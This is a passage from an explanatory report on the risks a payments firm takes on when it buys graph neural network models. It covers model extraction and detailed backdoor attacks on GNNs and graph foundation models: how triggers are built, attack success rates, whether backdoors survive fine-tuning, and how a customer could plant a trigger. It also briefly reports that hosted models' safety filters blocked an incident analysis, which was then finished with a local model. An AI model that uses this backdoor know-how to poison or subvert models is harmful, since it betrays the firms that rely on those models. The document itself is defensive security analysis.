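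An attacker interested in one particular pair would do much better. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 20% chance that a certain merchant banks with a certain supplier. With the same error rates, a positive result is 15 times as likely if the link exists as if it doesn't, so it should raise the rival's estimate to about 79%.

A later attack, *LinkTeller* (2022), changes one account's data and measures how much the model's answers for other accounts change. Answers for directly linked accounts usually change most, those for accounts a few steps away change less, and those for accounts beyond the model's reach do not change at all.

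The payments firm's exposure depends on where its links are stored. If a provider trains a shared model on the firm's ledger, or keeps the ledger in a pooled graph that other clients can query, those clients may be able to test for links. Pooling makes the provider's data valuable, but it also exposes more of that data to theft by clients. If the service instead receives the firm's records with each request and then discards them, other clients can learn much less.

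### Laboratory demonstrations: finding data used without permission

A provider could also train on a client's ledger without permission and sell the resulting model to others. Authors and artists have sued AI companies over similar conduct. *GraphGuard* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to look for such unauthorized training in graph models. It assumes that a developer obtains someone's graph without permission, trains a model on its own machines and uploads the model to a hosting service. The host cannot see how the developer trained it.

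The owner of the graph has to prepare in advance. It alters the graph so that any model trained on it will respond to it more distinctively, a technique known as radioactive data. If the owner later suspects a hosted model, it sends the model the data attached to its nodes but leaves out the links, which it wants to keep private. A common two-layer GNN computes

$$f(A, X) = \text{softmax}\left(\hat{A}\,\text{ReLU}(\hat{A} X W^{(0)})\,W^{(1)}\right)$$

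where *X* is the table of node data, *Â* is a scaled table of links and the two *W*s are learned parameters. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and softmax turns the results into probabilities. If the owner submits a graph in which every node connects only to itself, *Â* becomes the identity matrix and drops out:

$$f(I, X) = \text{softmax}\left(\text{ReLU}(X W^{(0)})\,W^{(1)}\right)$$

The model now bases its output for each node on that node's data alone. A second model, trained to recognize how outputs differ between training data and new data, turns those outputs into a score between 0 and 1. A score above a set threshold indicates misuse.

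On four real datasets, this method detected misuse nearly 100% of the time. Wu and colleagues also describe a remedy in which the host fine-tunes the model on artificial graphs to remove the influence of the misused data. In their tests, this reduced accuracy by less than 5%.

For a small business, the main difficulty is that the method relies on an honest host. Wu and colleagues assume that the host is a company such as Amazon or Google, separate from the developer under suspicion. Many sellers of graph predictions both train the model and control the service, so a dishonest one could recognise the test and change its answers. The firm must also mark its ledger before sharing it, which rules out data it has already handed over. It would have to mark a copy, because marking alters the records and its own books must stay accurate.

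A positive result would justify asking questions but would not prove misuse. Even if the test wrongly flagged only 1% of models that involved no misuse, a firm that tested 200 such models would get about two false positives.

### Laboratory demonstrations: copying a model through its answers

Clients can also harm providers by recording a model's answers and using them as labels to train a copy. Researchers call this model extraction. *GraphIP-Bench* (Zhao, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve such attacks, all with only black-box access, and twelve defences on ten public graphs. It measured success by fidelity, the share of test cases in which the copy and the original agree.

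They concluded that copying is easy with a moderate number of queries. For one family of attacks, fidelity rose quickly until the attacker had used about half of the largest query allowance, then levelled off. Some attacks needed no real data. One of these reached an average fidelity of 72.9% on a network of products that customers buy together, using only a twentieth of the largest allowance.

The results were uneven, however. With that small allowance, the weakest attack on the product network averaged 35.5%. Another attack averaged about 68% with a tenth of that allowance, but its three runs varied so much that at least one must have failed almost completely. Copying was also harder on graphs whose linked nodes usually belong to different classes. Fraud graphs may be like this, because thieves deal mostly with honest victims.

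Fidelity, the share of accounts on which a copy agrees with the original model, can also be misleading when fraud is rare. If the original flags one account in 200, a worthless copy that flags none still agrees with it 99.5% of the time. A provider checking whether someone has stolen its fraud model should compare which accounts each model flags.

Copying a model could be very cheap. Zhao and colleagues note that earlier attacks often needed no more queries than the graph had nodes. One query for each of 5,000 accounts, at 1 cent a query, would cost 50 dollars, compared with 200,000 dollars a year for building a model in-house in the earlier example. A firm that scores all its accounts every day would collect that many answers on its first day, without doing anything suspicious. A large commercial model may take many more queries to copy, since the benchmark's standard target was a tiny GNN.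 But *Defending against Model Extraction for GNNs with Model Reprogramming* (Wen, Wang and Huang, 2026) cites research in which attackers also copied graph foundation models.

Most of the defences in the benchmark did little to stop copying. Some return less information by adding noise to the scores, rounding them or giving only the most likely label. Others plant a watermark, a secret pattern meant to let the owner recognise a copy. Several watermarks worked almost perfectly on the original model but largely disappeared from the copies.

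Some watermarks consist of a trigger that makes the model give a secret response, so they work much like a backdoor that the owner planted for protection. A buyer who found such a trigger could not immediately tell whether it was a watermark or an attack. Before signing, the buyer should therefore ask the provider whether the model contains a watermark and how it affects predictions.

Wen and colleagues propose a more active defence, GraphRP. It compares the structure of each incoming graph with patterns learned from normal queries and computes a number between 0 and 1. The model answers normally when the number is near 0, but as it approaches 1, the system distorts the answers to make them less useful for training a copy. In their experiments, GraphRP lowered the accuracy of copies by up to 17% compared with the best earlier defences, while largely preserving accuracy for normal users.

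This defence assumes that thieves send unusual graphs and honest clients send familiar ones. But a dishonest client can submit its own ordinary records, and an honest firm with an unusual business might receive deliberately distorted answers and never find out. The risk to honest firms seems greatest with graph foundation models, which providers sell for use on graphs unlike those in the training data. Before relying on such a service, a buyer should test the service on accounts whose true status the buyer already knows.

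Providers withhold a model's parameters partly to make theft harder, since a client without them must pay for queries and leave a record of them. A provider may make theft harder still by returning only labels, without scores. Each restriction also removes information the client could have used to check the model.

Buyers also have some interest in this secrecy. Zhao and colleagues point out that a thief who steals a fraud model can learn where its decision boundaries lie. The thief could then privately test thousands of transfers on the copy and send only those the copy doesn't flag.

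### Depending on one provider

A provider can also let its clients down without any attack. A payments firm that ran its fraud checks through the KumoRFM-2 interface would have lost them when the interface failed during NVIDIA's takeover of Kumo. If the firm needed link prediction, it could not have switched to the commercial version of NVIDIA's downloadable model instead.

A smaller change can also do harm. Suppose the payments firm blocks every account that scores above 0.9, which is normally 1% of its 5,000 customers. An update that raises all the scores slightly may leave the accounts in the same order but put 2% of them above 0.9. The firm would then block 50 more customers, even though the model would be just as accurate as before by the provider's usual measure. A contract can require notice of updates, and the firm can rescore a fixed set of accounts after each update.

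A provider's rules may also block a customer's work during an incident. After its July breach, Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with language models hosted by other companies. The providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. Hugging Face finished the work with an open-weight model on its own machines, and it now advises others to have one ready before an incident. For the payments firm, the equivalent is its fallback rules or an old copy of its fraud model.

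Keeping an old copy has its own problems, because the copy depends on old libraries. If the maintainers stop working on a library, its security faults may go unfixed, and it may eventually fail on newer machines. Moving to another library can require rewriting the model. For their benchmark, Zhao and colleagues had to build each type of GNN in two rival libraries, because some defences worked with only one of the two. A buyer should ask which libraries a model needs and when each was last updated. A client that only buys predictions avoids this work, but may never learn that its provider has neglected the work.

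Finally, clients of one provider are all exposed to the gaps in its model, as well as to break-ins at the provider. Suppose a thief must spend 30,000 dollars to discover a kind of transfer that a fraud model misses, and can then steal 5,000 dollars from each firm that uses the model. The thief would lose money attacking a single firm with its own model, but could steal 200,000 dollars from 40 firms that use the same one. The thief could even subscribe to the service and practise on it. A firm's own rules are useful even if they are crude, because a thief can't practise against them by subscribing to the provider's service.

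## How does a backdoor enter a graph model, and does it survive fine-tuning?

A backdoor enters a graph model when someone sets up the model's training so that a chosen pattern, the trigger, produces a chosen answer. In a payments firm's fraud model, the trigger might be a small ring of accounts that send each other particular amounts, and the chosen answer would be "honest". A thief could attach such a ring to the account they plan to steal with. The model would still catch other thieves, so the firm would have little reason to suspect it.

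### The attacker's two aims

Let *f*₀ be the model that honest training would have produced, and *f* the backdoored one. *G* is an ordinary graph, *G* ⊕ *t* is the same graph with the trigger *t* attached, and *y*\* is the attacker's chosen label. Xi, Pang and colleagues (2020), in *Graph Backdoor*, write the attacker's aims as two equations, which in simpler notation are

$$f(G) = f_0(G) \qquad \text{and} \qquad f(G \oplus t) = y^*$$

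The backdoored model gives the same answers as the clean model on ordinary graphs (left-hand equation), so it is just as accurate on them. When the trigger is present, it gives the attacker's label regardless of the true label (right-hand equation).

The two aims hardly conflict, because ordinary data almost never contain the trigger. Suppose a simple fraud model computes the score 2*x* − 5 − 20*t*, where *x* is an account's number of foreign transfers at night and *t* is 1 if the account carries the trigger and 0 if it doesn't. The firm blocks every account with a positive score. An account with four such transfers scores 3 and is blocked, but with the trigger attached it scores −17 and passes. For accounts without the trigger, the last term is zero, so the score is the same as it would be in a model without the backdoor. If one ordinary account in 10,000 carried the trigger by chance, the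 backdoor could change at most 0.01% of decisions about ordinary accounts.

A GNN has to recognise the trigger with the same parameters it uses for everything else, which usually lowers its accuracy a little. In tests on whole graphs, Xi and colleagues found that larger triggers lowered accuracy slightly more, though always by less than 3.6 points. They also found that a more capable model was easier to attack. When they increased the number of times a model combined neighbours' data from one to three, its ordinary accuracy rose from 92.2% to 95.2%, and the attack's success rate rose from 95.4% to 99.1%. A buyer who chose a simpler model for safety would therefore lose accuracy and get little extra protection.

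Researchers measure the aims with two numbers:

$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{\text{inputs with the trigger that receive } y^*}{\text{all inputs with the trigger}}$$

$$\text{accuracy drop} = \text{accuracy of } f_0 - \text{accuracy of } f \quad \text{(on ordinary inputs)}$$

If 200 fraudulent accounts carry the trigger and the model labels 180 of them honest, the attack success rate is 90%. But if a model without the backdoor would have missed 60 of those 180 anyway, the attacker gained only 120. The success rate means little unless you also know how often the model gives the same label when there is no trigger. Measuring the accuracy drop requires a copy of the model without the backdoor. Researchers have one because they planted the backdoor themselves, but a buyer usually doesn't.

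### From fixed triggers to tailored ones

Zhang, Jia and colleagues described the simplest version of the attack in *Backdoor Attacks to Graph Neural Networks* (2020). The attacker inserts the same small subgraph into some of the training graphs and changes their labels to a target label. Because the altered graphs share this subgraph, the model learns to associate it with that label. The attacker can then insert the subgraph into a new graph to make the model predict the target label. Xi and colleagues, also in 2020, call their own attack the first on GNNs, but Yang, Li and Li treat the fixed-subgraph attack as the founding work in their survey.

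A fixed trigger is the same in every graph, so a defender who finds it once can search for it in the others. It also isn't adapted to its surroundings. Five accounts that all pay each other might be normal among market traders but conspicuous among pensioners. Xi and colleagues therefore trained a second model, a trigger generator, that generates a different trigger for each graph.

Xi and colleagues compared three versions of the attack. The first used a fixed shape with the same data on every node, the second used a fixed trigger with an optimised shape and data, and the third used tailored triggers. On a task that classified molecules as toxic or not, the success rates were 80.2%, 85.5% and 99.8%, and the accuracy drop never exceeded 0.6 points. On a graph of Bitcoin transactions, the success rates were 52.1%, 68.6% and 89.7%, with accuracy drops of about 1 point. They think tailoring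 helped more on Bitcoin because the graph was much larger and its local structure more complicated.

These attacks changed the label a model gives to a node or a whole graph. Researchers have since attacked link prediction too. The method in *Effective backdoor attack on graph neural networks in link prediction tasks* (2024) uses a single node as its trigger.

### Attacks on graph foundation models

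An attacker may not know what the buyer of a graph foundation model will use it for, or even which labels the buyer will define. Three recent papers deal with this in different ways. Luo and colleagues attack the pre-trained model with a method called GFM-BA. In *Stealthy Dual-Trigger Backdoors*, Xue, Lai and colleagues (2025) attack a prompt, a short list of learned numbers that adapts the model to a task, and leave the model itself unchanged. In *Trojaning the Alignment*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2026) attack two of the materials people use to build such models: a public graph and a text encoder, which turns text into numbers.

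| | Luo and colleagues | Xue and colleagues | Lin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | November 2025 | October 2025 | August 2026 |
| Attacker's assumed access | Controls pre-training; knows nothing about the buyer's task; can attach triggers later and watch the results | Can inspect the public model but not change it; knows the task's data; publishes the prompt | Can add to a public graph and supplies the text encoder; cannot change labels or see the buyer's graph model |
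| Test data | Three citation networks and two networks of products bought together | Four graphs with text, including citation networks and Wikipedia articles | Three citation networks and a network of Wikipedia articles |
| Attack success rate | 78.5–100% when the attacker chooses the label | 86.1–98.3% with five examples per class | 92.4–100% |
| Accuracy on ordinary inputs | 54.4–80.6%, with no drop because the weights do not change | 48.5–69.7%, at most 3.2 points below a clean prompt | 18.9–94.6%, at most 3.4 points below a clean model |
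| Success after the buyer's fine-tuning | 96.0–99.3%, tested only where the attacker cannot choose the label | 55.7% and 49.9% on two graphs; up to 72.8% and 89.5% for a hardened version | Not tested |

Some of the ordinary accuracies are low because the tasks are hard. Luo and colleagues gave their models only five labelled examples per class, and the largest graph Lin and colleagues tested on has 40 classes.

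GFM-BA handles the missing labels by working with the model's internal representation of each node, which is a list of numbers. Luo and colleagues chose points spread widely across the space of possible representations and trained a generator to make triggers that move a node towards any one of them. After the buyer deploys the model, the attacker tries a few triggers and keeps one that produces the desired label. An earlier method, CrossBA, could push triggered nodes only into a single class that the attacker could not choose. On a citation network with seven classes, it therefore produced the desired label about one time in seven.

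In GFM-BA, a generator learns to exploit weaknesses that ordinary pre-training left in the model. Luo and colleagues call this a backdoor attack, but it doesn't change the model's weights. The released file is therefore the same one an honest provider would release.

The prompt attack can alter far fewer numbers, because a prompt contains far fewer than a model. To compensate, Xue and colleagues used two triggers together. A language model rewords the text of the node that the attacker wants misclassified, and the attacker links that node to a few others whose text comes from the existing graph. With only one added node, the success rate was still between 72.0% and 84.4%.

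*Trojaning the Alignment* explains why an attacker may need both kinds of trigger. These models learn by matching each node's place in the graph with the text that describes it. If an attacker alters only the links, the node's unaltered text pulls its representation back toward the correct position. If the attacker alters only the text, the node's graph representation barely changes. In one test by Lin and colleagues, 6% of poisoned nodes ended up closer to the attacker's class than to their true class when only the links were altered, 5% when only the text was altered, and 97% when both were.

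None of the three papers tested payment data. The closest experiment, by Xue and colleagues, was on detecting automated accounts in social networks, where the attacker wants a bot to pass as a human. They trained on one network and tested on another, then swapped them. The attack on a graph foundation model succeeded 97.4% of the time in the first test and 100% in the second. But in the first test the model's ordinary accuracy was only 58.4%, when guessing would give about 50%. An ordinary GNN in the same test had an attack success rate of 99.8% and an accuracy of 51.0%. A model with no backdoor that always answered "human" would have scored about the same.

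### What fine-tuning removes

A buyer might hope that fine-tuning on clean records would erase a backdoor. The simple fraud model above shows why it may not. Let *b* be the coefficient of *t*, which starts at −20. A standard training step changes it by

$$b \leftarrow b - \eta \sum_i (p_i - y_i)\, t_i$$

where *pᵢ* is the model's estimate of the probability that account *i* is fraudulent, *yᵢ* is 1 if it really is and 0 otherwise, and *η* is the size of the step. If none of the buyer's accounts carry the trigger, every *tᵢ* is zero. The coefficient stays at −20 however long the buyer trains.

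In a GNN, the trigger and the ordinary task share parameters, so fine-tuning can weaken the backdoor by accident. Researchers call this backdoor forgetting, and its extent depends on which parameters change. When Luo and colleagues fine-tuned a pre-trained GNN, a few parameters changed a lot and most barely changed. They therefore trained their trigger generator to depend on parameters that were unlikely to change.

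In 2020, Xi and colleagues took a public model that other researchers had pre-trained on 456,000 molecules, added a backdoor, and fine-tuned all of its parameters for two new tasks. The attack still succeeded 99.0% and 96.4% of the time, with accuracy drops of 1.2 and 0.1 points. The attacker had a small advantage, because Xi and colleagues assumed access to 1% of the data for each new task. Luo and colleagues describe earlier attacks as assuming that the model stays unchanged after delivery, which isn't quite fair to this work.

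They also replaced the last part of the system, which turns the graph model's numbers into a label, with conventional methods such as a random forest. The attack's success rate stayed between 90.1% and 99.5%. A payments firm could therefore inherit a backdoor even if it used a downloaded graph model only to produce extra columns for its own table model.

GFM-BA's success rate fell by 0.6 to 4.0 points when Luo and colleagues fine-tuned the model. But they ran this test only on attacks in which the attacker cannot choose the label. In a fraud model with two labels, such an attack might cause every triggered account to be flagged as suspected fraud, which would not help a thief. The buyer in the test also had only five labelled examples per class. A firm that fine-tunes with thousands of labels might change the model more.

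Fine-tuning did much more damage to the malicious prompt. Xue and colleagues trained it further on ten clean examples per class, and the success rate fell from 92.9% to 55.7% on one citation network and from 95.3% to 49.9% on another. Three older attacks, which they had adapted to prompts, fell to between 15.6% and 17.0% on the first network. That is close to the 14% expected if a model spread its answers evenly across the network's seven classes.

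The two results probably differ because the attacks reside in different places. Fine-tuning a prompt changes the numbers the attacker trained, whereas GFM-BA relies on a large set of weights that mostly stay the same. Xue and colleagues also built a hardened version by adding random disturbances during training, so that the backdoor would still work if the prompt changed a little. At its strongest, this version kept a success rate of 72.8% on the first network and 89.5% on the second.

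Even a weakened backdoor can be worth using. If each attempt independently has a 50% chance of success, a thief with three accounts has an 88% chance of getting at least one past the model. The buyer would also see no warning in the model's accuracy, since fine-tuning raised the malicious prompt's accuracy on the first network from 68.0% to 73.7%.

A buyer can avoid this attack by training a prompt from scratch. In a separate test on the same network, a clean prompt trained on ten examples per class reached 70.8% accuracy. For a buyer with that many labels, the downloaded prompt added roughly 3 points, which seems too little to justify trusting an unknown source.

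In the attack by Lin and colleagues, the buyer unknowingly creates the backdoor by training a graph model in the normal way with the altered graph and text encoder. Lin and colleagues did not test whether later training on clean data would remove the backdoor.

Some ways of using a model make a backdoor even less likely to fade. In-context learning changes no parameters, and a correction like the one Ranjan and colleagues trained for RT-J leaves the original weights intact. The correction might cancel a backdoor's effect, but removing it would restore the original model along with the backdoor. None of the attack papers tested RT-J or Kumo's models, which work differently from the models those papers covered.

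### Could a customer place the trigger?

A customer of the payments firm can open accounts, choose the amount, time and reference of each transfer, and wait for an account to age. The customer cannot delete other people's transfers or rewrite old records. A realistic trigger must therefore be something a customer can add to the graph.

The Bitcoin experiment by Xi and colleagues fails this test, although its data are the closest to a payment ledger. The attacker replaced existing parts of a graph of 5,664 transactions with triggers, but a real Bitcoin user can't rewrite confirmed transactions. The attacker also had access to the whole graph and the classifier. The target label was the rarer of the two, which was probably "illicit", whereas a thief would want their transactions labeled legitimate. This attack would be more useful to someone who wanted a competitor's payments blocked.

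An attack can still succeed under practical limits. Xi and colleagues also attacked a detector of malicious Android apps, in which the graph represents the parts of a program that call one another. They allowed only changes that left the app working, such as adding calls that do nothing. The attack succeeded 94.3% of the time when it could change only the links and 96.2% when it could also change the nodes' data. Without the restriction, the figures were 97.2% and 100%. The equivalent in a payment graph would be harmless transfers among the thief's own accounts. Nobody in these papers tried that, so the Android result only suggests what a thief might manage.

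Xi and colleagues warn that if an attacker controls only a few accounts in a social network, the network's normal changes may cancel out the fake links that form the trigger. The model's output is also harder to change for accounts with many neighbours, so a trigger attached to a busy merchant might have little effect. This may not help the firm, because the account a thief wants most to protect is usually their own, and they can keep its activity and connections low.

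GFM-BA attaches three linked nodes to the target, which a customer could imitate by opening three accounts. Giving those accounts the right data is harder, because the attack computes whatever numbers work best, while a payments firm calculates many of its numbers from behaviour. A thief can bring a new account's average transfer to 40 dollars in an afternoon but cannot make the account six years old. *Adaptive Backdoor Attacks with Reasonable Constraints on Graph Neural Networks* (2025) similarly criticises earlier attacks on node predictions for putting no reasonable limits on the trigger nodes' data.

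An attacker using GFM-BA also needs feedback, because they have to try several triggers. Luo and colleagues give the example of fake shoppers who watch how an online store's recommendations change. A thief gets feedback by seeing whether each payment goes through. But the thief may lose an account after a failed trial, and the feedback is less useful if the firm delays its decisions or reviews them by hand.

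Text may be the easiest trigger for a customer to place, because customers write their own payment references and merchants often write their own descriptions. The attack by Xue and colleagues would suit a fraud model that reads such text. Its weakest assumption is that the attacker knows the text in the buyer's data, which a private ledger would not reveal. They also tested the attack without this knowledge by preparing the prompt on one citation network and using it on another. It succeeded 89.0% of the time, and 86.6% when the networks were swapped, so keeping the text secret gives little protection by itself, at least when the two graphs cover similar subjects and use the same labels.

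The attacker Lin and colleagues describe would struggle to poison a payments firm's own ledger, although they name fraud screening as a possible target. The poison rate in their main tests was 40%, apparently of the labelled training nodes, and the attack's success rate was already high at 10%. If a firm has 3,000 labelled accounts, 10% is 300, and few thieves could open that many without attracting attention. A provider that pre-trains on public graphs is a much easier target, because outsiders can contribute to those graphs freely.

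### Does the attacker need the provider's help?

The answer depends on how the buyer obtained the model. A provider that trains a custom fraud-detection model sees the buyer's graph and labels, so it has all the knowledge that the early attacks required. It can use a fixed trigger and doesn't need the more elaborate methods designed for foundation models. A provider that sells predictions by query doesn't need a backdoor, because it can change the predictions it returns.

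A dishonest employee at the provider might still need a backdoor, because the employee cannot rewrite answers openly and the altered model has to pass the company's own accuracy tests. A backdoored model can pass them, and the employee can then sell triggers to thieves. With the tailored attacks, the thieves need continuing access to the trigger generator, which leaves more evidence than sharing one fixed pattern would. An intruder on the provider's machines could also plant a backdoor and sell triggers.

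Other attackers don't need help from anyone at the provider. An impostor can add a backdoor to a public model and publish the altered copy under a similar name. Checking the file against the developer's published checksum would expose the altered copy, but not a malicious prompt, because the prompt is a separate file used with a genuine model. In the attack by Lin and colleagues, the provider may be a victim too, if it trains on a public graph that someone has altered and uses a text encoder from the same source.

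GFM-BA may require the least cooperation. Luo and colleagues assume that the attacker controls pre-training, but their method starts from a finished model and leaves it unchanged. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable pre-training graphs could in principle train the same trigger generator. The attack would therefore still be possible even if an honest provider released an untouched model and the buyer verified every byte of it.

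## Can a buyer find a hidden fault before accepting a model?

A buyer can find some hidden faults before accepting a model, but it can't show that none remain. It can check where the file came from and how well the model handles ordinary cases. If it has access to the parameters or the training data, it can also look for signs of a backdoor. Checking the file's origin costs least, so a small firm should start there.

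### Checking where the file came from

The simplest way to check where a model came from uses a hash, a kind of checksum. Changing a single parameter produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same hash. A download that matches the developer's published hash is therefore the developer's file. But if the hash is on the same web page as the file, an attacker who takes over the page can replace both.

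A digital signature makes the thief's job harder. The developer signs the hash with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) describes how Sigstore, a free signing system, does this for software. Sigstore ties each signature to the signer's login identity and records it in a public log. The buyer recomputes the hash, compares it with the signed one, and checks that the signature belongs to the expected developer. The Open Source Security Foundation's model-signing specification applies the same approach to models. The developer lists the hash of every file in a release and signs the list.

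Hashing a model takes a small buyer very little time. An ordinary processor needed up to 26 seconds to hash an 8.6-gigabyte language model, according to Gan and Ghodsi, so the 10-gigabyte Kumo download would take about half a minute. They made hashing up to 269 times faster by moving it to the graphics chip, which is useful to a company that loads models constantly. Gan and Ghodsi want companies to check a model at every load, because an insider can alter a stored copy. They cite an intern who tampered with AI models at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

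Sentry can also compute a separate hash for each layer of a model. A firm that fine-tunes only some layers can then confirm that the others still match the developer's release, even though the hash of the whole file has changed.

A valid signature proves that a particular party released the file and that nobody has altered it since, but it proves nothing about how the model was trained. Gan and Ghodsi assume that the provider is secure, but if a dishonest employee plants a backdoor before the provider signs the model, the signature will still be valid. An impostor can also sign a malicious model under their own name, and it will pass the check unless the buyer notices the wrong name.

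Python developers have often saved models in a format called pickle, which can carry instructions that run when someone opens the file. Newer formats such as safetensors store only the numbers and a description of how to arrange them. A buyer that insists on one of these newer formats and refuses any accompanying script removes one way for a download to steal passwords. This does not keep out a backdoor, which consists of ordinary parameters and can be stored in any of these formats.

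A bill of materials lists the components of a piece of software. For an AI model, it should also name the training data, any earlier model the developer built on, and the code that trained it. The list for version 1.1 of NVIDIA's Kumo model would include TabICLv2. For a model like those Lin and colleagues attacked, it would include the public graph and the text encoder. If somebody later finds that one of these components was poisoned, the buyer can use the list to check whether its model is affected.

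A buyer who relies on the list has to trust whoever wrote it. Gan and Ghodsi point out that buyers have no certain way to verify the build details on a model's description page. In a stronger arrangement, which software companies already use, each party in the chain signs a record of what it did and which files it used. The buyer can then check that the records are consistent, for instance that the dataset one company released is the one another company trained on. Even a complete chain of records does not show that the dataset was clean.

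### What an acceptance test can prove

Suppose the payments firm tests a model on 3,000 independent, ordinary accounts whose true status it knows, and the model gets every one right. If the model's true error rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^{3000} = 0.05 \quad \text{so} \quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/3000} \approx \frac{3}{3000} = 0.1\%$$

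If the model makes no errors on 3,000 ordinary accounts, the firm can be fairly confident that it makes at most one error per 1,000 such accounts. A real fraud model will rarely have a perfect score. If it makes 30 errors on the 3,000 accounts, the firm can be fairly confident that its error rate is at most about 1.4%.

The bound for fraud alone is much weaker. At one fraud per 200 accounts, the test includes only about 15 frauds. By the same calculation, a model that catches all 15 could still miss up to 18% of all frauds. To lower that bound to 1%, the model would have to catch 299 frauds without missing any, which would require a random sample of about 60,000 accounts.

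Accounts in a graph are also not fully independent, because linked accounts share neighbours and a GNN combines their data. If the 3,000 accounts came from 100 tight clusters of 30, and the model were either right or wrong about each whole cluster, the test would effectively contain 100 cases and the bound would be about 3%. A firm can reduce this problem by choosing test accounts from different parts of its graph.

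These bounds don't apply to an attacker, because they assume that future accounts resemble the test accounts. Suppose the trigger occurs by chance in one ordinary account per million. A test on 3,000 accounts has a 0.3% chance of including one. Even then, the firm would notice only if the account was fraudulent, since "honest" is the right answer for an honest account. But a thief who knows the trigger can put it on every account they use. The model could have an error rate below 0.1% on ordinary accounts and still pass 90% of the thief's accounts.

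Testing more accounts doesn't solve this. If the trigger is a particular set of five transfer amounts, each under 100 dollars and exact to the cent, there are about 10²⁰ possibilities. At a million tests a second, trying them all would take about 3 million years. A buyer has to narrow the search, and most of the methods below do that.

### Probing the model with altered inputs

A buyer with black-box access can change an input slightly and see whether the answer changes. *Black-Box Robustness Probing of Graph Neural Networks for VLSI Circuit Netlists* (Karn, Knechtel and Sinanoglu, 2026) tried this on GNNs that analyse chip designs, where each node was a logic gate and each edge a wire. One task was to detect hardware Trojans, which are malicious circuits added to a chip. The Trojans were in the designs, so the experiment did not test for backdoors in the models.

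The researchers put the models on a cloud service to imitate machine learning as a service (MLaaS), then altered the data attached to nodes. The table shows their main model's accuracy before and after the alteration.

| Task | Accuracy on ordinary inputs | Accuracy on altered inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Finding Trojans, one gate at a time | 100% | 16% |
| Finding Trojans in parts of a circuit | 99.0% | 90.3% |
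| Finding Trojans in whole circuits | 92.9% | 64.3% |
| Naming the type of each gate | 92.3% | 69.3% |

A perfect test score was a poor guide to how the model would handle slightly unusual inputs. The figures for whole circuits come from only 14 circuits, so each one accounts for about 7 percentage points. Some of the changes may have been impossible in a real chip, since the data included counts, such as the number of wires entering a gate.

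Probing was more informative for comparing models. Three models that look for Trojans gate by gate had accuracies between 97.8% and 100% on unaltered inputs, but the alterations changed 46.5% of one model's answers, 72% of another's and 84% of the third's. On whole circuits, the model that had been least stable on single gates was the most stable. A payments firm choosing between two services should therefore probe both on the task it needs.

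Karn and colleagues say their method needs only inputs and outputs, but they chose the alterations with projected gradient descent, which uses the model's gradients to find the most damaging change. A customer without the parameters would have to estimate those gradients. Their Trojan detector used 26 numbers per gate, so estimating a gradient by changing one number at a time takes 27 queries. Running 40 steps for each of 100 nodes would take 108,000 queries, or 1,080 dollars at 1 cent each. The service would also have to return scores, because a plain label usually stays the same when an input changes only a little.

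One of their measures also looks unreliable. For single gates, they report that altering a prediction takes a change of size 20, yet changes limited to size 5 altered 84% of predictions. The count of changed answers is easier to interpret, and a buyer can compute it without specialist knowledge.

Probing like this finds fragile models, which is useful because ordinary thieves also vary their behaviour. It is unlikely to find a backdoor that requires several new accounts with particular links, because small changes to an existing account's data will not create those accounts.

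### Looking inside the model or its training data

A buyer with more access can look for traces of the backdoor itself. Explanation-based detection starts with a tool that finds the small part of a graph that a prediction depends on most. An ordinary prediction usually draws on many links and node attributes, while a backdoored one may depend almost entirely on the trigger. Yang and colleagues describe in their survey a version that sets a threshold using trusted clean graphs. It flags any new graph that scores above the threshold and removes the suspicious part before the model makes its prediction.

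How well detection works depends heavily on the attack and the tool. In *DShield*, Yu, Ma and colleagues tested two forms of explanation-based detection on poisoned training graphs, one using a tool called GNNExplainer and the other using PGExplainer. Against one attack on Cora, a citation network, GNNExplainer lowered the attack success rate from 81.7% to 4.6%, but the rate was 82.3% with PGExplainer. Against a different attack on a network of images, PGExplainer lowered the success rate from 56.9% to almost zero, while GNNExplainer lowered it only to 38.6%. A buyer doesn't know which attack it faces, so it can't choose the right tool in advance.

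Both forms can raise false alarms, because a GNN sometimes relies on a small part of the graph for an honest account too. Suppose 1% of the models on offer have a backdoor, and a detector flags 80% of backdoored models and 5% of clean ones. A flagged model then has a 14% chance of having a backdoor, while a clean result lowers the chance from 1% to 0.2%. An alarm would justify asking the provider questions, but not accusing it of anything.

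Another defence, adapted from work on making models robust to small changes, is to train the model on many randomly thinned copies of the graph, with some nodes removed and some data hidden, so that the trigger is often incomplete. Yu and colleagues included this as a baseline. Against UGBA, an attack that makes its trigger nodes resemble their neighbours, thinning lowered the success rate from 93.3% to 59.7% on PubMed, a network of medical papers, but only from 97.5% to 90.4% on Cora. On the image network it stopped UGBA completely, but ordinary accuracy fell from 50.9% to 40.5%. Accuracy was almost exactly 40.5% on that network against every attack they tried, which suggests that the model was giving most ordinary nodes the same answer.

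#### DShield: comparing two views of the training data

DShield, the method that Yu and colleagues propose, looks for poisoned nodes in the training graph. Suppose an attacker has attached triggers to some fraudulent accounts and labelled them "honest". The defender trains one GNN with the labels and another without them. The model with labels learns to place the poisoned accounts near the honest ones. The model without labels has no reason to do so, because the poisoned accounts still behave differently. For each pair of accounts with the same label, DShield calculates

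$$D_{ij} = \max\left(D_{ij}^{\text{without labels}} - D_{ij}^{\text{with labels}},\ 0\right)$$

where the terms on the right are the squared distances between the two accounts in each model. If a poisoned account and an honest one are 9 apart without labels and 2 apart with them, the result is 7. Two honest accounts might be 3 and 2 apart, which gives 1. A clustering program then separates the accounts that differ from the majority.

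Some attackers leave the labels correct and alter only the data attached to nodes. To detect these attacks, DShield also compares which attributes the model relies on for each node, since its predictions for poisoned nodes tend to depend heavily on the same few. It then trains a new model without the suspicious nodes and adds a penalty to discourage it from learning their pattern.

DShield lowered the UGBA attack's success rate on Cora from 97.5% to 1.3%, while the next best defence left it at 54.5%. Ordinary accuracy fell by less than a percentage point. DShield was weaker against some other attacks. It lowered one attack's success rate on a large citation network from 82.9% to 35.7%, and the TRAP attack's success rate on PubMed from 48.3% to 45.8%.

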